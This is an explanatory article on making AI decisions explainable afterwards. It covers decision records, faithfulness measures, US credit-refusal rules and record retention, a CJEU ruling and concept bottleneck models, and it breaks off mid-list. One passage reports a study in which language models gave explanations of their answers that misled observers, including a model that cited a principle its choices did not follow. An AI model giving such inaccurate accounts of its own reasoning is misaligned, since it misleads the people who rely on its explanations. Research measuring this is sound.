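# Building AI systems that can explain their past decisions: human-readable terms and decision records

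## What a system needs before it can explain a past decision

An explanation of an automated decision is an account, in terms a person can understand and check, of how a computer system got from particular inputs to a particular output. Banks use such systems to assess loan applications, hospitals to estimate patients' risks, and car makers to steer vehicles. People tend to want an explanation only after a bank has refused a loan or a car has crashed, and by then it may be too late to produce one. A doctor who gave no reasons for a diagnosis can still give them a year later if the patient sues. But an artificial intelligence (AI) system keeps only what its designers built it to keep, and unless they planned for later questions, it may delete everything that led to its output.

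*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez and Kortz, 2017) sets out what that planning involves. Finale Doshi-Velez, a computer scientist, and Mason Kortz, a lawyer, wrote it for a Harvard working group of legal scholars, computer scientists and cognitive scientists. The group last revised the paper in 2019, and the wording differs between versions ("terms" in one version are "factors" in another). In *Designing Artificial Intelligence to Explain Itself*, the announcement of the paper by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Kortz said that people naturally describe their own thinking as cause and effect, "although not always with great accuracy", whereas developers have to build that capacity into an AI system on purpose.

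### Three questions and four requirements

In everyday speech almost any clarifying information counts as an explanation, including a general description of how a system works. The group means something narrower: a description of how a decision-maker took one set of inputs and reached one conclusion. It should let an observer judge how far a given input influenced the output, which comes down to answering at least one of these questions:

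- What were the main factors in the decision? After a custody ruling, for instance, people may want to confirm that the judge considered the child's interests.
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision? This matters most when a piece of information has both proper and improper uses.
- Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or two different-looking cases the same one? A bank may properly consider income, but not give it more weight for one applicant than for another in much the same position.

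The questions come from a survey of American law. The group found little consistency in when the law demands an explanation. For example, a judge must give reasons for a criminal sentence, but nobody can compel a jury to say why it believed a witness. The group found much more consistency in what people want to know when they ask for an explanation, so engineers can build systems to answer those specific questions.

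For an AI system to explain a past decision in human-readable terms, Doshi-Velez and Kortz write, "we must both list those terms and allow the AI system access to examples". Designers should also store data from each decision so that someone can later "reconstruct and probe" it.

1. List the terms. A human-interpretable term, or "term" for short, is a named property that a person can recognise and check, such as "high blood pressure" or "short credit history". Research papers usually call it a concept.
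2. Supply examples from which the system can learn each term.
3. Store data from each decision. The result is a decision record, which ideally holds the inputs, the intermediate values, the output, the time, and the version of the system that produced it.
4. Keep the means to test the decision later. A tester needs the record and also a working copy of the system, which the group's sentence takes for granted.

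### Why terms need examples

Many of these systems are neural networks. A neural network is a program that turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers through successive layers of simple arithmetic. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function (often one that replaces negative totals with zero) and passes the answer on. The intermediate numbers are called the network's activations.

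A computer sets a network's weights during training. It runs the network on many examples, compares the outputs with the desired ones, and adjusts the weights slightly each time to reduce the error. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), written for lawmakers by the USCC, a US congressional commission, defines a model's parameters, including its weights, as its learned numerical values. In an ordinary deployed network, the weights stay fixed until the developer updates the network, while the activations are new for every input. A developer can therefore save the weights once per version, but must either save the activations for each decision or recompute them from stored inputs.

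An AI system's inputs don't come labeled with the terms people use. A camera image reaches the network as pixel values, and a hospital system may take in tens of thousands of variables to represent what a doctor describes in one word, such as sepsis. To link inputs to terms, developers generally have to train the system on large amounts of raw data that people have labeled with the terms that apply. The group expects few difficulties where a law or regulation fixes the terms in advance. Litigation is harder because the relevant terms often emerge only after the event. A lawyer can ask a human witness to explain the same decision in new words, but an AI system can't do this without examples of the new term. The parties can sometimes quickly train a substitute for the missing term, or agree on one. Sensitive terms such as race also need examples, because without them nobody can check whether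 a system has inferred the property from other data.

### Explaining a system from outside

The group is confident that all this is workable because it distinguishes explanation from transparency, meaning knowledge of a system's inner workings. Doshi-Velez and Kortz see no more need to trace bits through a machine to explain its decision than to trace signals through a person's neurons to explain their choice. A legal explanation has to show how certain factors affected the outcome in one situation. A tester can often find that out by changing the inputs and watching the output, without the system's owner having to reveal trade secrets.

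For the same reason they treat the explanation system as separate from the AI system. The AI system takes an input *x* and produces a prediction *ŷ* (read "y-hat"), which its designer hopes will match the true state of the world, *y*. The explanation system takes the same *x* and produces a rule that people can read, *e*ₓ, which yields its own prediction *ỹ* ("y-tilde"). The rule has two properties to satisfy:

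- It is a local explanation, meaning that it accounts for one decision and need not describe the system's behaviour in general. Payment history may explain one applicant's refusal and low income another's.
- It has counterfactual faithfulness, meaning that it still holds when the facts change a little. An applicant who hears that low income was the reason will expect a different answer once the income rises. The group asks this only of related cases: an explanation about a frail, elderly patient should carry over to a similar patient who is less frail, but need not fit a young cancer patient.

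In symbols, *ỹ* should equal *ŷ* for *x* and for inputs close to *x*. Anyone who can run both systems can count how often that is so. Writing *f* for the AI system and *x′* for a nearby input:

agreement = (number of nearby inputs where *e*ₓ(*x′*) = *f*(*x′*)) ÷ (number of nearby inputs tested)

A regulator could then require a certain level of agreement, or require explanations in only some proportion of cases, which would let designers use more complex logic for the few cases that need it.

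Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the system did and correctly predicts what it would do if something changed. It does not depend on whether the system was right, so the true answer *y* does not appear in the formula. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) retells a medical example. A model for predicting death from pneumonia had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk, probably because asthma patients in the data had received prompt and aggressive treatment. "Asthma reduced this patient's score" would be a faithful explanation of that model's output, and a useful one, because any doctor who read it would see that something was wrong.

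### A worked example

Suppose a hospital's triage system, far simpler than a real one, takes each arriving patient's oxygen saturation (the share of the blood's oxygen-carrying capacity in use), heart rate and age as inputs. It gives two points for each percentage point of oxygen saturation below 96, one point for every ten heartbeats a minute above 80, and half a point for every ten years of age above 40. It outputs "urgent" if the total is nine or more and "can wait" otherwise. The tester sees only the inputs and the output.

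A 70-year-old arrives with oxygen at 92% and a heart rate of 110. The system adds 8 + 3 + 1.5 = 12.5 points and outputs "urgent". Months later, someone asks why. The hospital has stored the inputs, so a tester can run a counterfactual test by entering them again, changing something, and rerunning the system.

| Change to the stored inputs | Points (hidden from the tester) | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
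| None | 12.5 | Urgent |
| Oxygen from 92% to 96% | 4.5 | Can wait |
| Heart rate from 110 to 80 | 9.5 | Urgent |
| Age from 70 to 40 | 11 | Urgent |
| Heart rate to 80 and age to 40 | 8 | Can wait |

The patient would have waited with normal oxygen, so oxygen was decisive. Heart rate and age were decisive only in combination, which a tester who changed one input at a time would have missed. The same method works for comparing similar cases. If another 70-year-old with a heart rate of 110 had oxygen at 94%, the score would be 8.5 and the output "can wait". Oxygen is the only difference between the two patients, so it accounts for the different outcomes.

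Suppose the explanation system offers a simple rule, "urgent if oxygen is below 94%". The tester tries it on 27 nearby patients, covering every combination of oxygen levels of 90, 92 and 94%, heart rates of 100, 110 and 120, and ages of 60, 70 and 80. The system marks all 18 patients at 90 or 92% as urgent, as the rule predicts. The rule predicts "can wait" for all nine patients at 94%, but it is wrong for four of them, whom the system marks as urgent: the three with a heart rate of 120, and the 80-year-old with a heart rate of 110. The rule therefore agrees with the system for 23 of the 27 patients, or 85%.

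A worse explanation can score almost as well as that 85%. The rule "urgent if heart rate is 100 or more" predicts "urgent" for all 27 patients and agrees with the system on 22 of them (81%), although heart rate alone did not decide this case. If the tester instead uses heart rates of 110, 120 and 130, because waiting patients tend to get worse, the oxygen rule drops to 20 out of 27 (74%) and the heart-rate rule rises to 25 (93%). The worse explanation then scores higher, even though the system and the patient are the same as before.

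Published measures of faithfulness also have this problem. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that any two of the three measures it examines can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. It traces such disagreements to choices that the general idea of faithfulness leaves open: what an explanation claims about the model, which changed inputs bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023), which Doshi-Velez co-wrote, makes a similar point about local explanations. They depend on a definition of "nearby", and it is hard to settle which correlations in the data, such as the one between sex and hormone levels, that definition should preserve. An agreement figure therefore means little without the list of comparisons behind it, and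 an auditor would benefit from fixing that list before running the tests.

The version of the system matters just as much. Suppose the hospital raises the threshold from nine points to ten the following month and keeps no copy of the old version. The patient's stored inputs still produce "urgent", so nothing looks wrong. But lowering the heart rate to 80 gives 9.5 points, which was "urgent" under the old threshold and is now "can wait". The tester would wrongly report that heart rate had been decisive.

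### Is a separate explanation good enough?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that explaining black box models is a mistake for high-stakes decisions and that developers should instead build models simple enough to read directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that an explanation that agrees with the system 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and that people who cannot tell which explanations are wrong have no reason to trust any of them. A rule can also match a system's outputs while relying on different information. Her example is a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data she has studied, so a rule that uses race might reproduce the predictions fairly well even though the model never uses it.

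Counterfactual tests detect the mismatched rule quite well. If a tester changes only race in the stored inputs, the rule's prediction changes but the model's does not. This works only when the comparisons include people who don't fit the usual correlation, which is another reason to choose comparisons carefully. The 10% of cases that the rule gets wrong are harder to address. Testing around an individual case, as in the triage example, can show where a rule fails, but it cannot cover every input that might matter.

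Attempts to measure the quality of explanations have given mixed results. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turned the output of four common explanation methods into predictors and checked how well each reproduced the original model on unseen data. Across 13 real datasets and 9 artificial ones, which method did best depended on whether the inputs were statistically related. They also tested existing quality measures on deliberately damaged explanations. Two of the measures, which reward simplicity and sparsity, gave better scores to the damaged explanations than to the originals.

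Language models complicate the picture, because they can write explanations of their own answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 of them on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two descriptions of heart patients that differ in one or two details. A second model saw the first model's answer to one case and had to predict its answer to the other, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

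(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rose from 80% to 85%, the score would be 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 25%. The models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations carried some information about their behaviour. But 5 to 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it did swerve when the sexes were reversed.

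Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own explanations predicted its behaviour better than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This is some evidence against placing the explainer entirely outside the system, but it is limited because the outside models did not probe the system with altered inputs, which is how the Harvard group's explainer gets its information.

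### People and machines as explainers

The Harvard group holds that an AI system should be able to explain its decisions wherever the law would require a person to do so. Otherwise, people could escape accountability by handing their decisions to a machine. According to Doshi-Velez and Kortz, people can explain a decision afterward without having prepared, but their explanations may be inaccurate or influenced by social pressure. AI systems can store exactly what they did and aren't subject to that pressure, but they need engineering work in advance, explicit lists of terms, and storage.

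The group's source on human inaccuracy is a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, whose work led many researchers to regard people's accounts of their own choices as largely invented afterwards. Newer evidence suggests that people can be more accurate than that. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 people in all. Participants made 100 choices between homes or films that varied on nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each one. The average correlation between the reported weights and the weights that best fitted their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Participants also identified their weights more accurately than observers who had seen all the same choices. Parents choosing schools were less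 accurate about their own weights. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, about 16% of 2,828 choices would have been different if the parents had used the weights they reported. Neither paper covers a situation like that of a doctor recalling a diagnosis a year later under threat of a lawsuit, so the findings weaken the group's doubts about human explainers but don't remove them.

The more important difference is timing. With a person, we can wait until somebody asks and then decide whether an explanation is worth the trouble. The designer of an AI system has to decide beforehand what to keep for every decision, including the great majority that nobody will question. Keeping less saves storage and protects privacy, but keeping too little can hide ordinary errors. Rudin points out that COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, requires more than 130 entries per person, so if clerks mistype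 1% of entries, over half the forms will contain a mistake. Finding those mistakes requires a record of the inputs as entered. Shen and colleagues still listed the choice of which data to log as an open problem, because auditors may later need to check for something nobody had anticipated. They considered the problem even harder when several AI systems interact at speed.

### Costs and alternatives

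Doshi-Velez and Kortz concede that explanation takes engineering effort and computing resources, and that this burden falls hardest on small companies. A firm might drop a smart toaster if the toaster had to explain why it classed the bread as ready. Systems may also be less accurate if designers reject a good solution because they cannot reduce it to factors that people understand. For a loan system, Doshi-Velez and Kortz think that society might accept slightly lower accuracy in return for a way to verify that the system does not discriminate. They admit they have little data on how large these drawbacks are.

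More evidence exists now, at least for inputs that come as tables of named quantities. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth for data of this kind, and reports that the competing algorithms in her work on New York's electrical grid differed by at most 1%. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) finds practically no gap between a readable model, which reached 0.8430, and the two best less readable ones, which reached 0.8439 and 0.8440. The readable model also scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while one of the others took over 19 minutes. However, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets, found that those designed to produce the sparsest models took significantly longer to train. Shen and colleagues described readable models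 for images and sound as a young field, so the loss of accuracy is much less certain there.

People can also hold a system to account without an explanation, by using statistical evidence about its overall performance. A landing system may have fewer accidents than human pilots, or a lender may approve more men than women with otherwise similar applications. Some kinds of discrimination show up only in such totals. But people cannot use an average to assign blame for a particular decision. Figures on the triage system's waiting times, for example, would not show why it sent one patient to the front of the queue. Another alternative is a formal guarantee, a mathematical proof that a system has some property, like the proofs that let people trust encryption. One could prove from the triage formula that lower oxygen never makes a patient less urgent. But such proofs need a precisely specified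 problem, and no proof would establish that nine points was a sensible threshold. The group recommends explanation for the remaining situations, where nobody can fully state the objective in advance and the inputs may contain errors.

The proposal rests on two claims about AI systems. The first is that it is "technically feasible" for them to give the kind of explanations the law expects from people. Doshi-Velez and Kortz say this is "generally" true but warn that such explanations may be "practically onerous"; the abstract they posted on a Harvard web page uses the weaker "often". The second is that testers can vary a system's inputs and repeat its computations "in a reproducible and robust manner"; otherwise, a stored decision would be of little use to them. The group reached both claims by argument, over more than a dozen meetings, and did not build a system to test them. Both hold for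 the invented triage system because its inputs already have names, its arithmetic gives the same result every time, and the hospital kept the record and the right version, but a real system may lack any of these.

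## Credit refusals: reasons fixed in advance and records kept by law

Consumer lending in the United States shares most features of the invented triage system. Lenders have scored applicants on named quantities such as income and length of employment for decades. Since the 1970s, federal law has required them to give refused applicants the reasons and to keep the file for a while. Consumer lending is probably the longest-running system that combines listed terms, stored records and later explanation.

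Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and two years later extended it to race, religion, national origin, age and some other grounds. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, has been responsible for since 2011.

### What a lender has to tell a refused applicant

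A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It can't just cite its internal policies or say that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score, according to the regulation quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*

The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and that the lender not leave out a principal one. If a lender refuses a loan because of the age of the applicant's car, the notice must give that reason, even if nobody can see how it relates to repayment. The commentary doesn't set a number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. When a computer scores the application first and an employee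 then reviews it, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed.

But the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against an applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short. The reason can be just a term, with no direction, amount or threshold.

Most lenders pick their reasons from a list of standard, human-readable statements, known as reason codes, written long before the application arrives. The sample form in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* has 23 of them, including "Limited credit experience", "Bankruptcy" and "Unable to verify income", plus a line for "Other". A lender that uses factors not on the form must add them, because ticking the closest item does not satisfy the rule. For example, a lender that looks only at references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient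 credit references".

### A scorecard with five factors

Suppose a lender awards points for five factors and approves anyone who reaches 170. One applicant gets 145. The table compares the applicant's points on each factor with the maximum, the average for borderline applicants (those who scored 170 or slightly more), and the average for all applicants. The figures in brackets are the number of points by which the applicant fell short in each comparison.

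| Factor, as worded on the sample form | Applicant | Maximum | Borderline average | Overall average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Excessive obligations in relation to income | 25 | 60 (35) | 42 (17) | 45 (20) |
| Limited credit experience | 15 | 55 (40) | 28 (13) | 33 (18) |
| Delinquent credit obligations with others | 40 | 70 (30) | 48 (8) | 62 (22) |
| Number of recent inquiries | 30 | 40 (10) | 32 (2) | 33 (3) |
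| Length of employment | 35 | 40 (5) | 25 (−10) | 27 (−8) |
| Total | 145 | 265 | 175 | 200 |

The commentary approves two methods for choosing reasons from a score. The first picks the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for borderline applicants. In this case it ranks excessive obligations first, then limited credit experience, then delinquency. Inquiries come a distant fourth, and the lender could reasonably omit them. The second method uses the average for all applicants and ranks delinquency first, followed by obligations and credit experience. A lender that counted points below the maximum would start with limited credit experience. The commentary allows other methods like this only if their results are substantially similar to those of an approved method.

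So even a scorecard that anyone can check by hand has three candidates for the leading reason. This does little harm if the notice lists all three. If it lists only one, the applicant's idea of what went wrong depends on a comparison group that the notice leaves out.

The codes also give the applicant only the main factors in the refusal, not the changes that would have led to approval. An employee with the scorecard could work those out in a minute. This applicant was 25 points short. Bringing the debts to the borderline average would add 17 points, for a total of 162, which is still a refusal. Bringing credit experience to that level as well would raise the total to 175, enough for approval.

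### What the lender has to keep

The CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention* requires a lender to keep records of a consumer's application for 25 months after telling the applicant its decision. These include the application, any other recorded information used to evaluate it, the notice and the statement of reasons. For business credit the period is generally 12 months, and for businesses with revenues above $1 million it can be as short as 60 days. A lender that knows it is under investigation must keep its records until the matter ends.

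A lender whose system decides automatically, using only the items someone typed in, may keep just those items and discard the rest of the application. That preserves the inputs, which are the most valuable part of a decision record. But the section doesn't expressly require the lender to keep the version of the scoring system that processed them. If the lender changes its points table and loses the old one, a tester who reruns the stored inputs will have the same problem the hospital had after it raised its threshold.

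The retention period is also short. An applicant has five years to sue under the Act, but a lender that has heard of no complaint can legally delete the file almost three years before that deadline.

All of these duties still stood in December 2026. A rule issued in April, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), rewrote Regulation B's provisions on discriminatory effects, on discouraging people from applying, and on lending programmes for disadvantaged groups, but it left the sections on notices and record retention and the sample forms unchanged. Some states are going further. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that, from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and let them correct mistakes. Customers could then catch the kind of mistyped entry that worries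 Rudin, which a reason code would probably not reveal.

### When the points disappear

A scorecard gives each factor its own points, so there are always points to subtract. A machine-learning model, such as one that adds up the outputs of several hundred decision trees, produces only a total. Its inputs may have clear names, but no single number in the model represents the points for a factor such as credit experience.

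Lenders get around this with attribution methods, which divide the gap between the applicant's score and some reference score among the inputs. The best known uses Shapley values, after the economist Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 worked out a way to share a team's winnings among its players. To compute them, start with the reference applicant and switch the inputs one at a time to the real applicant's values, noting how far the score moves at each step. Because an input's effect can depend on which others have already switched, repeat this for every possible order and take the average:

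Shapley value of input *i* = average, over all orders, of (score just after switching *i* − score just before)

Three inputs have six orders. Twenty inputs have more than two quintillion, so software uses shortcuts or a sample of orders.

On a pure scorecard the order makes no difference. Each Shapley value is the applicant's points for a factor minus the reference points, so the Bureau's two approved methods are both Shapley calculations with different reference groups. The order matters when factors interact. Suppose a model takes off 24 points for high debts, 10 for a short credit history and 8 for many recent inquiries, and another 30 when a short history and many inquiries occur together. An applicant with all three problems loses 72 points. Here are three reasonable ways to divide those points among the three problems.

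| Method | High debts | Short history | Many inquiries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove one problem from this application | 24 | 40 | 38 |
| Add one problem to a clean application | 24 | 10 | 8 |
| Shapley values | 24 | 25 | 23 |

High debts rank last by the first method, first by the second and in the middle by Shapley values. A notice with room for only two reasons would leave out debts under the first method and inquiries under the other two. The arithmetic in the table is correct, and the rankings differ because the methods measure different things. A refused applicant probably wants to know what would have helped, and the first row comes closest to showing that.

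A model may have a dozen inputs that all concern debt, and the lender also has to decide whether to rank them separately or add them up under one reason code. Suppose three debt inputs each lower an applicant's score by 6 points and one late payment lowers it by 15. The late payment is the top reason for the refusal if the lender ranks inputs separately, but debt is the top reason, at 18 points, if the lender groups them.

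Satyapriya Krishna, Tessa Han and colleagues studied how much this matters with real models in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They interviewed 25 data scientists about what they considered a disagreement between two explanations, and 21 said they often ran into one. The researchers turned the answers into measures, such as the share of the most important inputs that two methods have in common and the share that both rank in the same position. They then applied six attribution methods to models trained on four datasets, including one of German loan applicants. The methods often disagreed, and data scientists who had to choose between conflicting explanations tended to rely on rules of thumb. The study measures agreement between methods, so it doesn't show which was right, and 25 interviews is a small sample. But it suggests that a lender's choice of software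 could affect the reasons it gives applicants it refuses.

### The two circulars and the Earnest settlement

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB said that lenders may not use a model so complicated that they can't give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit, and that a model's opacity doesn't excuse them from giving those reasons. It added in a footnote that attribution methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less readable models.

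A second circular, 2023-03, dealt with the sample list. Lenders had begun using data that the list's drafters had not anticipated, and some were still choosing reasons from the list even when they didn't fit. The Bureau wrote that if a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the notice should give details such as the type of business.

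Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both among dozens of documents withdrawn on 12 May 2025. In the notice, quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the CFPB called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but told its staff not to rely on the documents in the meantime. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, observes that the CFPB did not question the content of any of the documents in the notice.

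The withdrawal changed little for the sample list, since the rule against ticking the nearest item is in the regulation's own appendix. The loss of the 2022 circular matters more. Its central point still follows from the text of the regulation, which makes no exception for complicated models, but its warning about validating attribution methods has no obvious equivalent elsewhere in the rules.

States can act too. In July 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a settlement with Earnest Operations, a company that makes and refinances student loans (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The terms are in the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*. Earnest denies the allegations, and no court has tested them because the company settled.

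According to the Attorney General, Earnest employees who turned down an application by hand had to pick one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Earnest's models used educational variables, such as the rank of the applicant's school and the type of degree, but several versions of the menu left some of these out. When the true reason was missing, employees chose another one. Earnest later used a model to generate reasons automatically. Sometimes it produced no specific reason, and the application went to an employee, who had to work out the reason "without insight as to why" the model had declined it. Until 2018 underwriters could also override the model's recommendation, and the company had no practice for recording those exceptions.

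If the allegations are right, these are failures to prepare. The system used terms that nobody had put on the list, and the employee who had to reconstruct the decision had no way to test it. Even a perfect attribution method would not have helped an employee whose list of reasons did not include the right one.

The settlement requires far more than Regulation B does. Earnest must keep documentation of every decision its models make for four years. For each application, it must store the inputs, the model's prediction and how the company used that prediction. It must also maintain an inventory of each model's parameters and the dates the model was in use. Together, these records are almost a full decision record, including the model version. The company must also adopt methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models, and it must be able to check the accuracy of each reason on every individual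 notice. Rudin would approve of the interpretability requirement, and the accuracy check would be useful with any kind of model.

### Terms that a lender may not ask about

One of the variables in the Earnest case was the cohort default rate, the average rate at which former students of a particular college default on their loans. The rate does not include race, but the Attorney General alleged that it penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. A variable that stands in for a protected characteristic is called a proxy, and a machine-learning model can combine several inputs that look harmless separately into one. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can also act as proxies, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

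The obvious tests are to compare outcomes for applicants of different races who are otherwise alike, or to see how well the model's inputs predict race. Both require knowing the applicants' race. But the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* forbids lenders to ask credit applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, with a few exceptions. Mortgage lenders have to ask, so that regulators can monitor them. Under a 2026 CFPB rule, many small-business lenders will have to collect similar data about owners from 1 January 2028. Any lender may ask in order to test its own compliance, if it tells applicants that they need not answer. For an ordinary credit card, car loan or student loan, the lender usually has no record of the applicant's race.

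The ban is meant to keep lenders from using the information, but it also mostly keeps examples of sensitive terms out of the file. Doshi-Velez and Kortz wanted systems to have such examples so that somebody could check for those terms.

Lenders and regulators estimate instead. For sex they can use first names. For race the usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for health care and the Bureau later used to examine car lenders. It starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group, according to the census, and adjusts that share for where the applicant lives:

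P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to"; the results for all groups are then scaled to add up to one. Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black, and the applicant's neighbourhood is home to 4 in every 100,000 Black adults in the country but 1 in every 100,000 other adults. The two products are 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the estimated probability that the applicant is Black is 1.6 ÷ 2.2, or 73%. The method assumes that, within each group, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated, which is only roughly true.

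If a tester estimates a 73% chance that an applicant is Black, one option is to set a cut-off and treat everyone above it as Black. Some of those people won't be, and the mistakes distort the comparison of approval rates. Suppose the true approval rates are 60% for Black applicants and 80% for everyone else. If a quarter of the people labelled Black are not Black, and a tenth of the rest are, the measured rates are 65% and 78%, so the measured gap is 13 points instead of 20.

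That calculation wrongly assumes that the mistakes are random. Names and addresses identify Black applicants best in segregated neighbourhoods, where people may also have lower incomes and more refusals. Jiahao Chen, Nathan Kallus and colleagues examined the problem in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019). They used location as a proxy for race in mortgage applications where the applicant's true race was on file. When they classified applicants with a cut-off, the estimated gap was generally too large, and the size of the error depended heavily on the cut-off they chose. When they instead counted each applicant fractionally, for example as 73% Black and 27% not, the estimate tended to be too small. A lender that used both methods would at least get a sense of the range.

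All this concerns totals. An estimate of 73% can't settle whether race affected one particular refusal. A counterfactual test can't either, because race is not among the inputs and so can't be changed. The tester can change a suspected proxy, such as the applicant's college, and see whether the decision flips. A flip would show that the college mattered in that case, but showing that it stood in for race requires the group comparison.

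American lenders now have less reason to make that comparison. Until July 2026, Regulation B recognised an "effects test", under which a practice could be illegal because of its unjustified effect on a protected group, regardless of the lender's intent. The April rule removed this test. A neutral criterion now breaches the regulation only if someone designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or harm a group, so a proxy that arises unintentionally in a model would not breach it. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, reports that four organisations sued in May 2026 to overturn the rule but did not ask the judge to suspend it, and that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. Rouzer reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) that a second group sued in Massachusetts on 29 October. The change may also affect state enforcement.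 The Attorney General brought the Earnest case under Massachusetts consumer law, but her argument against using the cohort default rate was partly that it violated the federal Act.

### An Austrian phone contract

European law requires something closer to an account of the decision. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a person subject to a fully automated decision has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". On 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22).

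The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a €10-a-month contract. The refusal was based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a company that sells credit scores. CK asked how the company had reached its result, and it resisted, citing trade secrets. An Austrian court held in 2019 that the company had not given enough information. CK tried to have that decision enforced, but the city authorities in Vienna found that the company had already met its obligations. Another Austrian court then asked the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg for guidance.

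The Court of Justice ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's personal data to arrive at the score, in a concise and intelligible form. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, because most people could make nothing of it, and nor would a detailed description of every step. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. In other words, it pointed to counterfactual explanation as one acceptable form, and left it to the Austrian court to decide whether that would do in CK's case. (The EU's AI Act has a separate right to explanation.)

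For the scorecard applicant, a notice under Regulation B could read "excessive obligations in relation to income; limited credit experience". An explanation of the kind the Court had in mind might add that lowering the applicant's debts to the level of a typical borderline applicant would not have been enough for approval, but that lower debts and a longer credit history together would have been. The lender can only say this if it still has the inputs and the version of the scorecard it used. CK's dispute had lasted more than five years when the Court ruled, and an American lender with no notice of a complaint could have deleted the file long before that.

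Trade secrets don't automatically override the right. Austrian law generally excluded access when it would endanger a business secret, and the Court held that such a blanket rule is incompatible with the Regulation. A company that believes an explanation would expose a secret must show the material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person gets to see. Companies that explain decisions with counterfactuals may seldom need to do this, since one applicant's counterfactual reveals very little of the formula.

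## Knee X-rays and birds: training a network on a list of terms

The inputs to a credit scorecard already have names, but an X-ray is a grid of pixels, and no single pixel means "bone spur". To test whether a bone spur mattered, someone would have to edit the image itself. The usual remedy is to build terms such as "bone spur" into the middle of the network, where people can read and overwrite them.

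*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a standard method. Researchers were already recognising faces and animals from lists of attributes in 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon outperformed those systems, and using readable terms came to seem like giving up accuracy.

### Two stages

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, *g*, takes an image *x* and predicts a value for each term on the list. The second, *f*, takes those values and predicts the answer:

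*ĉ* = *g*(*x*), then *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*)

Here *ĉ* ("c-hat") is the list of predicted term values and *ŷ* is the answer, such as a grade of arthritis. The second part never receives the image, so anything that influences the answer has to pass through the bottleneck of named values.

To convert an ordinary network, the developer resizes one layer so that it has one unit per term, and adds a penalty during training whenever a unit's value differs from the label people gave for its term. Each training example therefore needs an image, the right answer and a label for every term. Once the network is in use, it needs only the image.

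### Three ways to train it

Koh and colleagues compared three training methods, which differ in what *f* learns from.

- Independent: the computer trains *g* to predict terms from images and, separately, trains *f* to predict answers from the terms that people recorded. Only in use does *f* receive *g*'s predictions, mistakes included.
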